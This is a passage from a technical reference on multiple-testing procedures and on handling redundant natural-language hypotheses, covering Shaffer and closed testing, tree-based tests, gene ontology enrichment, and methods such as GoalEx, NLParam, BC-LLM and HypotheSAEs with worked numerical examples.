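The analyst should count "contains an apology" and "contains no apology" as one test, because one rate is always 100% minus the other. But "model A apologises more often" and "model B apologises more often" have separate null hypotheses, which are both true if the rates are equal, so testing both at an overall level of 0.05 means using 0.025 for each. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (Wilson, 2026) avoids this stricter threshold when comparing a treatment's effects across groups of people. It uses one half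 of the data to choose a direction and the other half to test only that direction, at 0.05.

### Categories that exclude one another

If every answer is labeled exactly one of positive, neutral or negative, each model's three rates add up to 100%, so the three differences between the models add up to zero. If the null hypothesis of no difference is false for one label, it can therefore be true for at most one of the other two.

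*Modified Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedures* (Shaffer, 1986) turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. The method builds on Holm's procedure, which tests the smallest p-value at 0.05/*m* and, after each rejection, divides 0.05 by the number of hypotheses left. Shaffer divides instead by the largest number of null hypotheses that could still be true. One of Shaffer's examples, which compares the shares of passes, failures and incompletes in mathematics classes taught by two methods, has the same structure as the tone labels.

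The table applies both rules to 400 answers from each model.

| Tone | Model A | Model B | Two-sided p-value | Holm limit | Shaffer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 150 | 116 | 0.011 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| negative | 120 | 148 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| neutral | 130 | 136 | 0.65 | not reached | 0.05 |

Holm's procedure stops after the positive answers, while Shaffer's also reports the negative ones. The gain shrinks quickly as categories are added. With ten categories, Shaffer's second limit is 0.05/8 instead of Holm's 0.05/9, and the later limits are the same.

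The validator has to assign each text exactly one label. If it checks the three predicates separately, it may mark a sarcastic answer as both positive and negative, and the differences no longer have to add up to zero.

The number of null hypotheses that can be true together also changes when claims are one-sided. Suppose the claims are that model A has more polite mentions of refunds, more rude ones, and more mentions overall. If the overall claim passes first, at most one of the polite and rude null hypotheses can be true, so the analyst can test both at 0.05. If the polite claim passes first, the other two null hypotheses may both be true, because rude mentions may have fallen by just as much, so the next limit is 0.025. Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, use the same structure of two effects and their sum to show how logical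 relations can add discoveries.

### Closed testing

*Closed testing*, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976, is a general way to use such relations. Suppose the three hypotheses are that model A apologises, hedges and thanks the user more often, with p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20 respectively. The analyst tests each null hypothesis and every combination of them, which states that all the nulls in it are true. A hypothesis counts as a discovery only if the analyst can reject its null and every combination containing that null at the 0.05 level. The Simes method can supply the p-values for the combinations if the tests are positively dependent.

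| Combination of null hypotheses | Simes p-value | Rejected at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| apologises, hedges and thanks | 0.03 | Yes |
| apologises and hedges | 0.02 | Yes |
| apologises and thanks | 0.02 | Yes |
| hedges and thanks | 0.06 | No |

The apology hypothesis passes, but the hedging hypothesis fails despite its p-value of 0.03, because the data are compatible with no difference in either hedging or thanking.

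Every test can use the full 0.05 level because one of the combinations contains exactly the true null hypotheses. Any false discovery requires rejecting that combination, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Logical relations between hypotheses reduce the number of combinations to test. If the null hypotheses for any two of the three tone labels are true, the third must be true as well, so every pair is equivalent to the full combination. One overall test is therefore enough, and if it is significant, each label can be tested at 0.05. Shaffer also gives this shortcut. For the counts above, a chi-squared test of all three labels has a p-value of 0.025, and the positive and negative labels are then both significant.

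Without logical relations among the hypotheses, the number of combinations grows exponentially, and sixty hypotheses have more than a billion billion. Goeman and Solari point out that a combination needs a test only after every larger combination containing it has been rejected, which often avoids most of the tests.

### Testing from broad to narrow

With a tree, the analyst tests only some of the combinations. The hypotheses are arranged from broad to narrow, and the analyst tests a branch only after rejecting its parent's null hypothesis. In Meinshausen's 2008 method, the parent's null hypothesis is that every null hypothesis below it is true. If each parent has two branches, the analyst tests the top hypothesis at 0.05, each hypothesis on the next level at 0.025 and each on the third at 0.0125. Goeman and Solari explain that when a rejected parent has two final branches, the analyst can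 test both at double their usual level. If the parent was correctly rejected, at least one branch is a real difference, so at most one can be a false discovery.

Rejecting a parent hypothesis lets the analyst conclude that something below it differs and go on to test the branches, but it is not evidence that any particular branch differs.

The parent's test must fit its null hypothesis. In the refund example, applying Bonferroni to the p-values of the two narrow hypotheses gives the parent a p-value of 2 × 0.0007 = 0.0014. The parent passes, and both branches then pass at 0.025. If the analyst had tested the parent with the overall rate of refund mentions, which was 30% for both models, the procedure would have stopped there without rejecting any null hypothesis.

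A broad predicate can also dilute a narrow effect. Suppose "mentions a rude phone agent" is true of 5% of 1,000 reviews of one airline and 2% of 1,000 reviews of another, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0003. "Complains about the service" is true of 43% and 40%, with a p-value of 0.17. A tree procedure that starts with the broad predicate would stop there and never test the narrow one. Plain Bonferroni over 60 hypotheses would have detected the difference in complaints about phone agents, because its threshold is 0.0008.

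Wilson describes a compromise called the Trickle Down procedure. Each test uses only part of the available significance level, and the rest passes to the branches even if the test doesn't reject its hypothesis. If it does, the branches share the full level. The table assumes two branches at each step, a family-wise error rate of 5%, and that each test uses half the level available to it.

| Depth in the tree | Stop at any failure | Trickle Down, all tests above passed | Trickle Down, all tests above failed |
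|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0031 | 0.0004 |

In the airline example, if the parent hypothesis failed, the phone-agent hypothesis would still be tested at a level of 0.0063, which is ample. This protection roughly halves the levels for an analyst whose broad hypotheses pass, so it is worth using when narrow effects are likely to be rare or to cancel out.

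These methods control the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests. Controlling the false discovery rate requires other procedures, such as those in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016), which group the hypotheses into families by depth. For these procedures, as for Benjamini-Hochberg, dependence between the tests matters. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) notes that this dependence can be complex when all the p-values in a tree come from the same data.

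### Nested gene categories

Geneticists test nested hypotheses on a large scale. The Gene Ontology sorts genes into thousands of categories by function, and a gene in a narrow category also belongs to all the broader ones above it. Researchers start with a list of genes whose activity differs between two groups of patients, then use software to test whether each category contains more of these genes than chance would explain. A large excess of these genes in one narrow category can make several of the broader categories above it significant too.

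In *Improved scoring of functional groups from gene expression data*, Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer (2006) introduced two algorithms that discount a parent category for evidence its child categories already explain. The simpler one, *elim*, tests the narrowest categories first and removes the genes of any significant category from every broader category before testing those. The other, *weight*, reduces the influence of such genes instead of removing them. Both work from the bottom up, so they test a narrow category even if its parent isn't significant.

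*Gene set enrichment analysis with topGO* (Alexa and Rahnenführer, 2008) gives an example from leukaemia patients. The category "regulation of T cell activation" contained 19 genes, of which 12 were on the list, compared with about two expected by chance. Its p-value was 0.00000013. A narrower category, "positive regulation of T cell activation", contained 15 of the 19 genes and 9 of the 12. After elim removed those 15 genes from the parent category, three of the remaining four were on the list, and the parent's p-value rose to 0.0054.

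The result depends on the significance cutoff for the narrower category, which was 0.01 in this example. According to *Effect of Chemical Mutagens and Carcinogens on Gene Expression Profiles*, analysts typically divide 0.01 by the number of categories, which would give about 0.000003 here. With that cutoff, the narrower category would not have been significant, and the parent would have kept its original p-value.

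*Genomic Evidence for Convergent Molecular Adaptation in Electric Fishes* reports that both algorithms tended to be more conservative than separate tests in simulations. de Oliveira, Gomes and Feltes (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Benchmarking multiple gene ontology enrichment tools*, which compared 12 programs on gene lists built from known categories. topGO, whose default setting mixes elim and weight, was among the three most accurate and ranked the right categories near the top. But it found only 69% of them, while most programs found at least 90%. Discounting may not fully explain the low figure, since BiNGO, which tests categories separately, found 66%.

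The discounted p-values also lack an error guarantee, because each depends on which narrower tests passed on the same data. According to the current topGO manual from Bioconductor, an open-source software project for genomics, multiple testing theory "does not directly apply" to these p-values. An analyst could copy elim by dropping the texts that satisfy a significant narrow predicate and retesting the broad one on the rest. This is a reasonable way to shorten a list for readers, but the retest should not count as a separate discovery.

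### When a language model has drawn the tree

Gene software copies each gene into all the ancestors of its category, so the categories always nest. A language model can draw a tree whose categories don't nest. For example, it might place "mentions a rude employee" under "mentions a refund", although many reviews mention rude employees but not refunds. Branches in these model-drawn trees also often overlap, which the next section discusses.

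Despite this mistake, splitting the level down the tree still controls the family-wise error rate, provided the tree was fixed before testing, because Wilson's proof uses no logical relation between parent and child. But doubling the level for the last two branches is no longer safe. If there is a real difference at the parent but at neither branch, the analyst tests two true null hypotheses at 0.05 each, and the chance of a false discovery is nearly 10%. Rejecting the parent is also no longer evidence that one of its branches differs.

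Copying each child's texts up to its parent, as the gene software does, would make the columns nest but change what the parent means. For example, "mentions a refund" would become "mentions a refund or a rude employee".

To check the tree, the analyst can use the annotation matrix to compute the share of a branch's texts that also satisfy the parent, but annotation errors distort this share badly for rare predicates. In the earlier sports example, all 50 texts about a sports team were among the 200 about sports, so the true share is 100%. With the validator errors assumed there (10% of true cases missed, 5% of the rest wrongly accepted), only about 53% of the texts marked for the branch would also be marked for the parent. The analyst has to read some of the texts marked for the branch but not the parent to find out whether the tree or the validator is wrong.

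A safer design is to define the parent's null hypothesis as "none of the branches differs". The analyst tests it by combining the branches' p-values, and includes the broad predicate as one more branch. For refunds, the branches would be polite mentions, rude mentions and all mentions. Rejecting the parent then means that at least one branch differs, whatever the wording, so at most two of the three null hypotheses can be true and the analyst can test each branch at 0.025. A poorly chosen tree can still group unrelated claims and reduce power, but it cannot raise the error rate.

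## Learning a small set of predicates together

A marginal test evaluates each hypothesis alone, so every wording of a real difference can pass. A joint model fits several predicates at once, and each one improves the fit only if it explains something that the others don't. This discourages repetition without comparing wordings.

In the apology example, an analyst could fit a *logistic regression*, which uses the 0s and 1s in an answer's row of the annotation matrix to estimate the probability that the answer came from model A. The usual measure of fit is the *log-likelihood*, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the regression gives to the correct labels. With no predicates, every answer gets a probability of 50%, and the log-likelihood for 400 answers is −277.3. Adding "contains an apology" raises it by 2.7. Adding a second wording with an identical column does not raise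 it further, while an unrelated predicate with the same frequencies in the two models would raise it by almost another 2.7.

### A model with predicates as parameters

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong and colleagues built a family of joint models on one formula. The probability of a text *x* is

p(*x*) ∝ exp(*w*₁*d*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ(*x*))

where *d*₁(*x*) is 1 if the first predicate is true of the text and 0 otherwise, *w*₁ is that predicate's weight, and *k* is the number of predicates. The probabilities cover only the texts in the dataset and add up to 1.

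Suppose "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. A non-English sports text gets a score of e³, or about 20. Other non-English texts get 1, English sports texts get 0.14, and other English texts get 0.007. If the dataset contained equally many texts of each kind, about 95% of the probability would go to the non-English sports texts.

Two predicates with identical columns and weights of 1 and 2 give the same probabilities as one of them with a weight of 3. An exact copy therefore cannot improve the fit, whatever the weights.

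The clustering version assigns each text to one cluster. Each cluster has one predicate and spreads its probability evenly over the texts that satisfy that predicate, so a predicate true of 200 texts gives each of them a probability of 1/200. Texts that satisfy no predicate go into a background cluster that covers the whole dataset. If a text satisfies several predicates, its best cluster is the one whose predicate is true of the fewest texts.

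The classification version is a logistic regression on the predicates, with a separate weight for each predicate-class pair. Zhong and colleagues used it to find out when people preferred answers from Llama 3 70B to answers from Claude 3 Opus. In the version with three predicates, Llama did better when a query "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The last two probably overlap, but neither is a paraphrase of the other.

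### How the algorithm finds the predicates

A program can adjust a weight in small steps and keep the changes that improve the fit, but it can't adjust a sentence this way. Zhong and colleagues therefore temporarily replace each predicate with a direction in embedding space, which is a list of numbers like a text's embedding. They use the cosine similarity between the direction and a text's embedding in place of the predicate's 0 or 1 for that text.

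1. The analyst chooses the number of predicates, and the program starts with that many directions, each copied from the embedding of a random text.
2. The program fits the weights with the directions held fixed, then the directions with the weights held fixed, and repeats this ten times.
3. For each direction, it sorts a sample of texts by their similarity to the direction. A language model reads the sorted list and proposes predicates that describe the high-scoring texts.
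4. A validator checks the proposed predicates on the texts. The program keeps the five whose columns correlate best with the similarities, and the top one becomes the first version of that predicate.
5. The program sets each predicate's column to zero in turn and finds the predicate whose removal harms the fit least.
6. It fits a new direction for that slot while the other predicates stay fixed, then turns the direction into five candidates as before. The slot goes to whichever of the candidates and the old predicate gives the best fit.

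The benchmark experiments repeated steps 5 and 6 ten times. Because the other predicates stay fixed in step 6, the new direction tends towards texts that those predicates explain poorly. The old predicate stays if no candidate beats it, so a duplicate can remain when the language model proposes nothing better.

### Two paraphrases and one distinct predicate

Suppose the clustering version has three predicates for 1,000 airline reviews. The two wordings about staff are each true of 200 reviews, and 190 reviews satisfy both. The reviews about luggage satisfy neither. The *loss* is the negative log-likelihood, so a lower loss means a better fit.

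| Predicate | Reviews | Increase in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| describes rude staff | 200 | 16 |
| says the employees were impolite | 200 | 16 |
| mentions lost luggage | 100 | 230 |

Removing one of the staff predicates sends only ten reviews to the background cluster, where their probability drops from 1/200 to 1/1,000. Each review adds log(5), or 1.6, to the loss. Removing the luggage predicate affects 100 reviews, and each adds log(10), or 2.3. The program will therefore try to replace one of the two staff predicates.

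After one wording is removed, removing the other would raise the loss by 322, which makes it the most useful predicate in the model. Predicates therefore have to be replaced one at a time, because deleting all the low-scoring ones at once would remove both wordings and lose the largest finding.

Predicates that overlap without being copies are harder to remove. If the second predicate were "describes rude cabin crew", true of 50 of the 200 reviews about rude staff, removing it would raise the loss by 69. Removing an unrelated predicate true of 50 reviews would raise it by 150. The clustering version favours small clusters, so splitting a broad predicate lowers the loss even when the narrow one covers no new reviews.

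Annotation errors can also keep a paraphrase in the set. With the validator errors assumed earlier, two perfect paraphrases true of 200 reviews would each be marked 1 for about 220 reviews, 164 of them shared. Removing one paraphrase would raise the loss by about 85, because the model would have no other predicate to explain the 56 reviews marked 1 only for that paraphrase. Removing a correctly annotated predicate true of just 20 other reviews would raise the loss by 78, so the program would try to replace that predicate first.

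### Results on datasets with known answers

Zhong and colleagues tested the clustering version on 2,048 texts from each of five datasets, which had between 4 and 21 known topics. The classification test used 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each combining a topic, a location and a language. The table shows the average F1 between the columns of the learned predicates and those of the known ones.

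| Method | Clustering | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model for predicates | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Algorithm without steps 5 and 6 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Algorithm with random candidates instead of directions | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full algorithm | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GoalEx, an earlier clustering method | 0.62 | not tested |

GPT-3.5 wrote the predicates, so the absolute scores are of historical interest only. The differences between rows are more likely to hold for newer models, because the same language model was used with and without each step. Ordinary clustering of the embeddings, which produces no descriptions, scored 0.65, so describing the clusters in words barely reduced accuracy on average.

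The scoring for clustering paired each learned predicate with a different known topic, so a duplicate would take a slot needed for another topic and lower the score. But the researchers set the number of predicates from the known answer. An analyst with a new dataset doesn't have that information, and a model with too many slots still has to fill the extra ones, possibly with duplicates.

The lead over GoalEx came mostly from one dataset of US legislation, where the score was 0.45 against GoalEx's 0.33. On DBPedia, GoalEx scored higher, 0.75 to 0.68.

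### GoalEx and the penalty on overlap

*Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) introduced a clustering task called GoalEx. To solve it, a language model proposes 30 to 50 candidate predicates, and a second model checks each one on every text. A program then selects a set number of predicates from this fixed list so that, as far as possible, each text satisfies exactly one of them.

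A text receives a penalty of 1 if it satisfies none of the selected predicates and λ(*m* − 1) if it satisfies *m* ≥ 1 of them. The parameter λ sets the penalty for overlap and is usually 0.5. The table shows this rule applied to the three airline predicates.

| Selected predicates | Reviews missed | Repeat memberships | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both staff wordings | 790 | 190 | 885 |
| One staff wording and luggage | 700 | 0 | 700 |
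| All three | 690 | 190 | 785 |

Trying every selection would take too long with 50 candidates, so Wang and colleagues wrote the problem as an *integer linear program*, a standard form for choosing whole items under linear constraints. Each candidate has a variable that is 1 if the program selects it and 0 if not. Each text has a penalty variable that must be at least 1 − *m* and at least λ(*m* − 1). Minimising the sum of the penalty variables gives the penalty above, and existing software usually finds a good solution quickly.

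If the analyst asks for two predicates, the program picks one of the staff wordings and luggage. If the analyst asks for three and the list has no others, the program has to pick both staff wordings, even though the total objective value is worse than with two. The analyst could detect this by running the selection for several sizes and comparing the objective values.

The explicit penalty handles nested predicates better than the likelihood does. "Describes rude cabin crew" covers no new reviews and repeats 50, so adding it raises the loss by 25, whereas adding it to the clustering model improved the fit. The result for noisy paraphrases depends on λ. With the annotation errors described above, the second wording covers 56 new reviews and repeats 164. At λ = 0.5, adding it raises the loss by 26, so the program would leave it out. At λ = 0.3, the value Wang and colleagues used for two datasets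 with many topics, adding it lowers the loss by 7.

A penalty on overlap suits topics better than behaviours. Suppose 200 chatbot answers contain an apology and 200 contain hedging, with 140 containing both. Adding a hedging predicate to an apology predicate would raise the score by 60 for the newly covered answers and lower it by 70 for the repeats, so the program would reject it, even though apologising and hedging are different findings.

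On 12 open-ended problems with eight clusters each, 66% of texts satisfied at least one selected predicate and 60% satisfied exactly one, so about one in eleven of the covered texts fell into more than one cluster. Wang and colleagues list both this overlap and the low coverage as limitations.

### The overlap that remains

The later algorithm has the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues applied it to queries that people had sent to ChatGPT, forming six clusters and splitting each into four. They acknowledge that some descriptions overlap significantly and that the method returns similar predicates that add little information. For example, the cluster for screenplay requests and the cluster for help with writing or editing text both contained a subcluster for writing dialogue between characters, illustrated with the same query.

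Descriptions were repeated partly because a joint model discourages repetition only among its own predicates. The program fitted each group of four subclusters separately, so nothing in the second fit discouraged repeating a description from the first. GoalEx has the same problem when it builds a tree. In its tree for a set of arguments against spanking, "discusses the cycle of violence" appeared on both the first and second levels.

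To reduce the repetition, Zhong and colleagues propose either asking a language model to compare the predicates in pairs and remove similar ones, or penalising overlap between clusters more heavily. The first option applies the grouping procedure from earlier in this reference to a much shorter list, with only 15 pairs to compare for six predicates.

The method is also slow. For the ChatGPT queries, the program tried about 100 predicates on 1,024 texts, which took about 100,000 validator calls, most of them for candidates it then rejected. All the open-ended applications together cost at most $50, but rate limits slowed the work. The researchers suggest training a smaller model just to check predicates.

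### Later ways to limit repetition

Most later work of this kind uses *concept bottleneck models*, which predict a label from a small set of readable concepts. A concept plays the same role as a predicate, but its value may be a number between 0 and 1 or a strength.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) directly penalizes the average squared correlation across all pairs of concepts during fitting. Two concepts with a correlation of 0.9 contribute 0.81 to the average, and two with a correlation of 0.2 contribute 0.04. Because the correlations are squared, the penalty also applies to opposites. Like phi, it cannot distinguish paraphrases from different concepts that occur together.

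Other systems still remove duplicates by wording before they fit anything. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) delete a proposed concept if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to that of one already on the list. This approach has the problems with negation and fixed thresholds described earlier.

#### Letting the program choose the number

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an empty model and adds one concept at a time. The concepts are sparse autoencoder features, and the model learns to predict the output of an accurate but opaque classifier, the teacher. In each round, the program calculates what the chosen concepts leave unexplained in the teacher's output, looks for features active in the parts of the texts or images that the teacher relies on but the model does not, and adds the feature that best matches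 the unexplained remainder.

The program fits the chosen concepts by least squares, which leaves a remainder with no linear relation to any of them. An exact copy of a chosen concept therefore scores zero and cannot be chosen in a later round. The search stops when no candidate scores high enough, when the accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when several rounds bring no improvement, or when it reaches a fixed limit.

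On six image and two text datasets, the method needed about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that use no human annotation, with accuracy close to the teacher's. This is good evidence that many concepts in the larger models were unnecessary for prediction. It is weaker evidence about duplicate descriptions, because Stammer and colleagues name the concepts only after choosing them, and two features with different activity could still receive similar names.

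*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a related rule for images. It stops adding concepts when it reaches a set number or when every remaining concept is an exact weighted sum of those already chosen. Paraphrases rarely have exactly the same embedding, so the second condition would fail to exclude most of them.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, select criteria for judging chatbot answers. Their program adds the criterion that most increases a quantity called the *coding rate*, which grows when the embeddings of the chosen criteria point in different directions. For *n* criteria it is

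½ log det(**I** + **G**/(ε²*n*))

where **G** is the table of dot products between the embeddings, **I** is the identity matrix, det is the determinant and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. If the embeddings have length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. The table shows the effect of adding a second.

| Cosine similarity of the second criterion to the first | Coding rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
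| 0 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

If the list already has two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either one lowers the coding rate by 0.03, because the formula divides by a larger *n* and the copy adds no new direction. The program can therefore stop by itself, and it stopped at about 60 criteria drawn from 70 pairs of answers.

That number depends partly on the settings. Even if all the criteria were unrelated, the gain from the 60th would be about 0.001, below the minimum of 0.002 that the researchers set for updating the list. The program would then stop adding criteria whether or not distinct ones remained, so 60 is not a count of the distinct criteria in the data.

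The selected criteria made the language-model judge more accurate. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, it chose the better answer 82.3% of the time with these criteria, compared with 79.1% with randomly selected ones. The gain on a second benchmark was 1.3 points. Despite these gains in accuracy, the selection still relies on embeddings, which handle negation poorly.

*Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) treats the number of clusters as a compromise between simplicity, which favors fewer clusters, and similarity among the texts in each cluster, which favors more. This gives an analyst a range of reasonable numbers but does not identify one as correct.

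#### Keeping the duplicates and grouping them

*Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* (Xie, Khot and colleagues, 2025) describes Instruct-LF, a system that does nothing to avoid duplicates when it generates properties. A language model lists detailed properties of each text separately, which produces many repeats. The system then groups properties that tend to occur in the same texts and presents each group as one underlying factor. Each property belongs to only one group.

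The system also avoids having a language model check every property on every text. It trains a small embedding model to predict which properties came from which text, and fills in the matrix with the resulting scores. Human evaluators preferred its factors 1.8 times as often as those from the best alternative. But grouping by occurrence can also join properties with different meanings, like the shelter and earthquake predicates, so a factor is not necessarily a set of paraphrases.

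#### A Bayesian version

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) presents BC-LLM, a method that produces a collection of plausible models instead of a single best one. BC-LLM repeatedly drops one concept and prompts a language model for replacements, giving it the remaining concepts and a summary of a random half of the data. It then uses the other half to decide whether to accept a replacement.

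In the simplest version, the program compares the probability of the labels in the second half under the new concept with their probability under the old one. It always accepts a replacement that makes the labels more probable. If a replacement makes them half as probable, the program accepts it with a probability of 50%. This usually prevents a duplicate from displacing a useful concept. Suppose a model for medical notes already contains "mentions smoking", and a concept about unemployment makes the labels 20 times as probable. Replacing the unemployment concept with "has used tobacco" would lose that factor of 20, so the program would accept the change only about 5% of the time. If the slot already held another wording about smoking, the program would usually accept the swap because the labels' probability would change little.

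The analyst still chooses the number of concepts. In one test, Feng and colleagues generated labels from five known facts about patients, including smoking, alcohol use and unemployment, and fitted models with six concepts. BC-LLM recovered the known concepts better than the comparison methods, but its collection of models contained many variants of the smoking concept. They call this "expected and desired", because the data could not distinguish the variants. If two wordings give the same value for every note, adding notes would not help to choose between them, since they would always fit equally well.

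Variants that appear in different models are alternative wordings of one finding, so an analyst should group them before counting findings or judging their importance. In BC-LLM's models of hospital readmission after heart failure, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the models and "substance dependence" in 6%. If no model contained both, 82% included a concept about drug use.

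## Finding what each hypothesis adds to the others

An analyst who already has a list of hypotheses can also use a joint model to measure what each one adds once the others are accounted for. This changes the null hypothesis, with the drawback that two paraphrases of a strong finding can both fail the new test.

### Marginal and joint claims

Suppose the two models in the apology example also differ in how often they hedge.

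| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 100 | 50 |
| Hedged answers with an apology | 50 (50%) | 25 (50%) |
| Other answers | 100 | 150 |
| Other answers with an apology | 10 (10%) | 15 (10%) |
| All answers with an apology | 60 (30%) | 40 (20%) |

Model A apologises more often overall, so the marginal claim is true. But the two models have the same apology rate among hedged answers, and the same is true among unhedged answers. A logistic regression with both predicates therefore gives "contains an apology" a weight of zero.

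Both results are correct, but neither shows that hedging causes apologies. A company needs the marginal result to know whether its users will see more apologies, while an analyst counting how many separate things changed needs the joint one.

A joint result also depends on the rest of the list. If the analyst removes the hedging predicate, the apology predicate becomes significant again.

### Why two paraphrases can both look useless

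The *z-score* of a result is its size in standard errors. Suppose two wordings of one hypothesis each have a z-score of 4 when tested alone, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.00006, and their columns have a correlation *r* of 0.9. In a regression that contains both, the z-score of the first wording is approximately

(*z*₁ − *r* × *z*₂)/√(1 − *r*²) = (4 − 0.9 × 4)/√0.19 = 0.92

The second wording has the same z-score, and both p-values are about 0.36. An analyst who judges each wording by its own p-value would discard both and lose the finding. Each weight depends only on the few texts where the two columns disagree, and those texts contain little information.

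Testing the pair together avoids this mistake. The analyst compares the regression with one that omits both wordings, using the statistic

(*z*₁² + *z*₂² − 2*r* × *z*₁ × *z*₂)/(1 − *r*²) = (16 + 16 − 28.8)/0.19 = 16.8

If neither wording has any effect, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each omitted predicate. The p-value is 0.0002. The table shows how the results change with the correlation.

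| Correlation | z-score of each wording in the joint regression | Chi-squared for the pair | p-value for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.67 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 0.00007 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 16.8 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.0003 |

If the columns are identical, the regression has no unique solution, and software usually drops one of them or reports an error.

Small chance differences can also make one wording look misleadingly better than the other. If two wordings with a correlation of 0.9 had z-scores of 4.0 and 3.4 when tested separately, their joint z-scores would be 2.2 and −0.5. The first would pass at 0.05, and the second would seem to point weakly in the opposite direction. At that correlation, chance alone often produces a gap of 0.6 between the separate z-scores.

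### HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used joint regression to compare hypothesis generators. Their own generator, HypotheSAEs, looks for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as the star rating of a restaurant review. It works in three steps:

1. The program trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active features out of roughly a thousand.
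2. A *lasso* regression predicts the outcome from the features. The lasso adds a penalty for the total absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The program adjusts the penalty until the desired number of features remains, here 20.
3. For each remaining feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. The program repeats this three times and keeps the description that best predicts the feature's activity.

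Autoencoders have performed poorly on some other tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that these are tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. They argue that autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody had thought to specify.

A smaller model checked all 20 hypotheses on texts that the first three steps had not used. Movva and colleagues then put the resulting 20 columns, one per hypothesis, into a single regression and counted the hypotheses with a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. They call this count *breadth*.

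The HypotheSAEs paper compares its method with three others. NLParam is the algorithm from *Explaining Datasets in Words*, described in the previous section. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses, then asks for new ones based on the examples that those hypotheses got wrong.

| Significant hypotheses out of 20 | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
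|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on news headlines | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ratings in Yelp reviews | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Party of congressional speakers | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Total out of 60 | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs also cost less to run on the speeches, at $1.29 compared with about $70 for NLParam and $11 for HypoGeniC, even though it used 114,000 training texts and the other two methods used at most 20,000.

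A method that finds more significant hypotheses does not always predict better. On Yelp, HypoGeniC had fewer significant hypotheses but explained slightly more of the variation in ratings, 78% against 76%. Some of its best predictors, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restate the rating.

The share of Republican speakers was only one percentage point higher among speeches that discussed economic growth than among the others. With 12,000 speeches, this marginal difference is indistinguishable from zero, yet the predicate was significant in the joint regression. Speeches about growth probably also tend to mention budgets and taxes, which the regression accounts for separately. "Republicans discuss growth more often" would be a poor summary of this result.

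Movva and colleagues also used joint regression to check whether hypotheses added anything to earlier research. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after they added to the regression counts of 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other.

### Why paraphrases can all be significant

Movva and colleagues describe breadth as a measure that rewards distinct hypotheses and penalises redundancy. Yet two of their 15 significant hypotheses about headlines were "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared" and "mentions a surprising or unexpected action or outcome". Many readers would count these as one finding, although the first describes a reaction and the second an event.

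The Yelp list is more repetitive. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses concern bad service or staff behaviour, including "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". Two others concern enthusiasm and exclamation marks. Merging each group into one hypothesis would leave nine findings. HypoGeniC's 12 Yelp hypotheses include two nearly identical statements about returning to the restaurant or recommending it.

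Large samples explain much of this. Suppose two wordings have the same meaning, but the validator makes independent errors on each. A text marked positive for both is then more likely to have the property than a text marked positive for only one, so the second column improves the prediction. With enough texts, both weights become significant. At a correlation of 0.67, two wordings that each have a z-score of 4 when tested alone would both reach the 0.0025 threshold with about three times as many texts. At 0.9, they would need about 11 times as many.

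The Yelp test used 10,000 reviews. The second of the two rude-staff hypotheses quoted above explained 46% of the variation in ratings by itself, which corresponds to a z-score of about 92. If a regression included just two equally good wordings with a correlation of 0.99, each would still have a z-score of about 6.5, above the threshold of 3.0.

The effect of duplicates on breadth therefore depends on the amount of data. Adding a second wording of a true finding can lower the count by one in a small sample, because both wordings fail, but can raise it by one in a large sample.

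### Annotation errors and false distinctions

Annotation errors can also make a predicate look useful when it adds nothing. In the table of apologies and hedging, the apology predicate had no effect after accounting for hedging. Suppose the validator misses 10% of hedged answers and wrongly marks 5% of the other answers as hedged.

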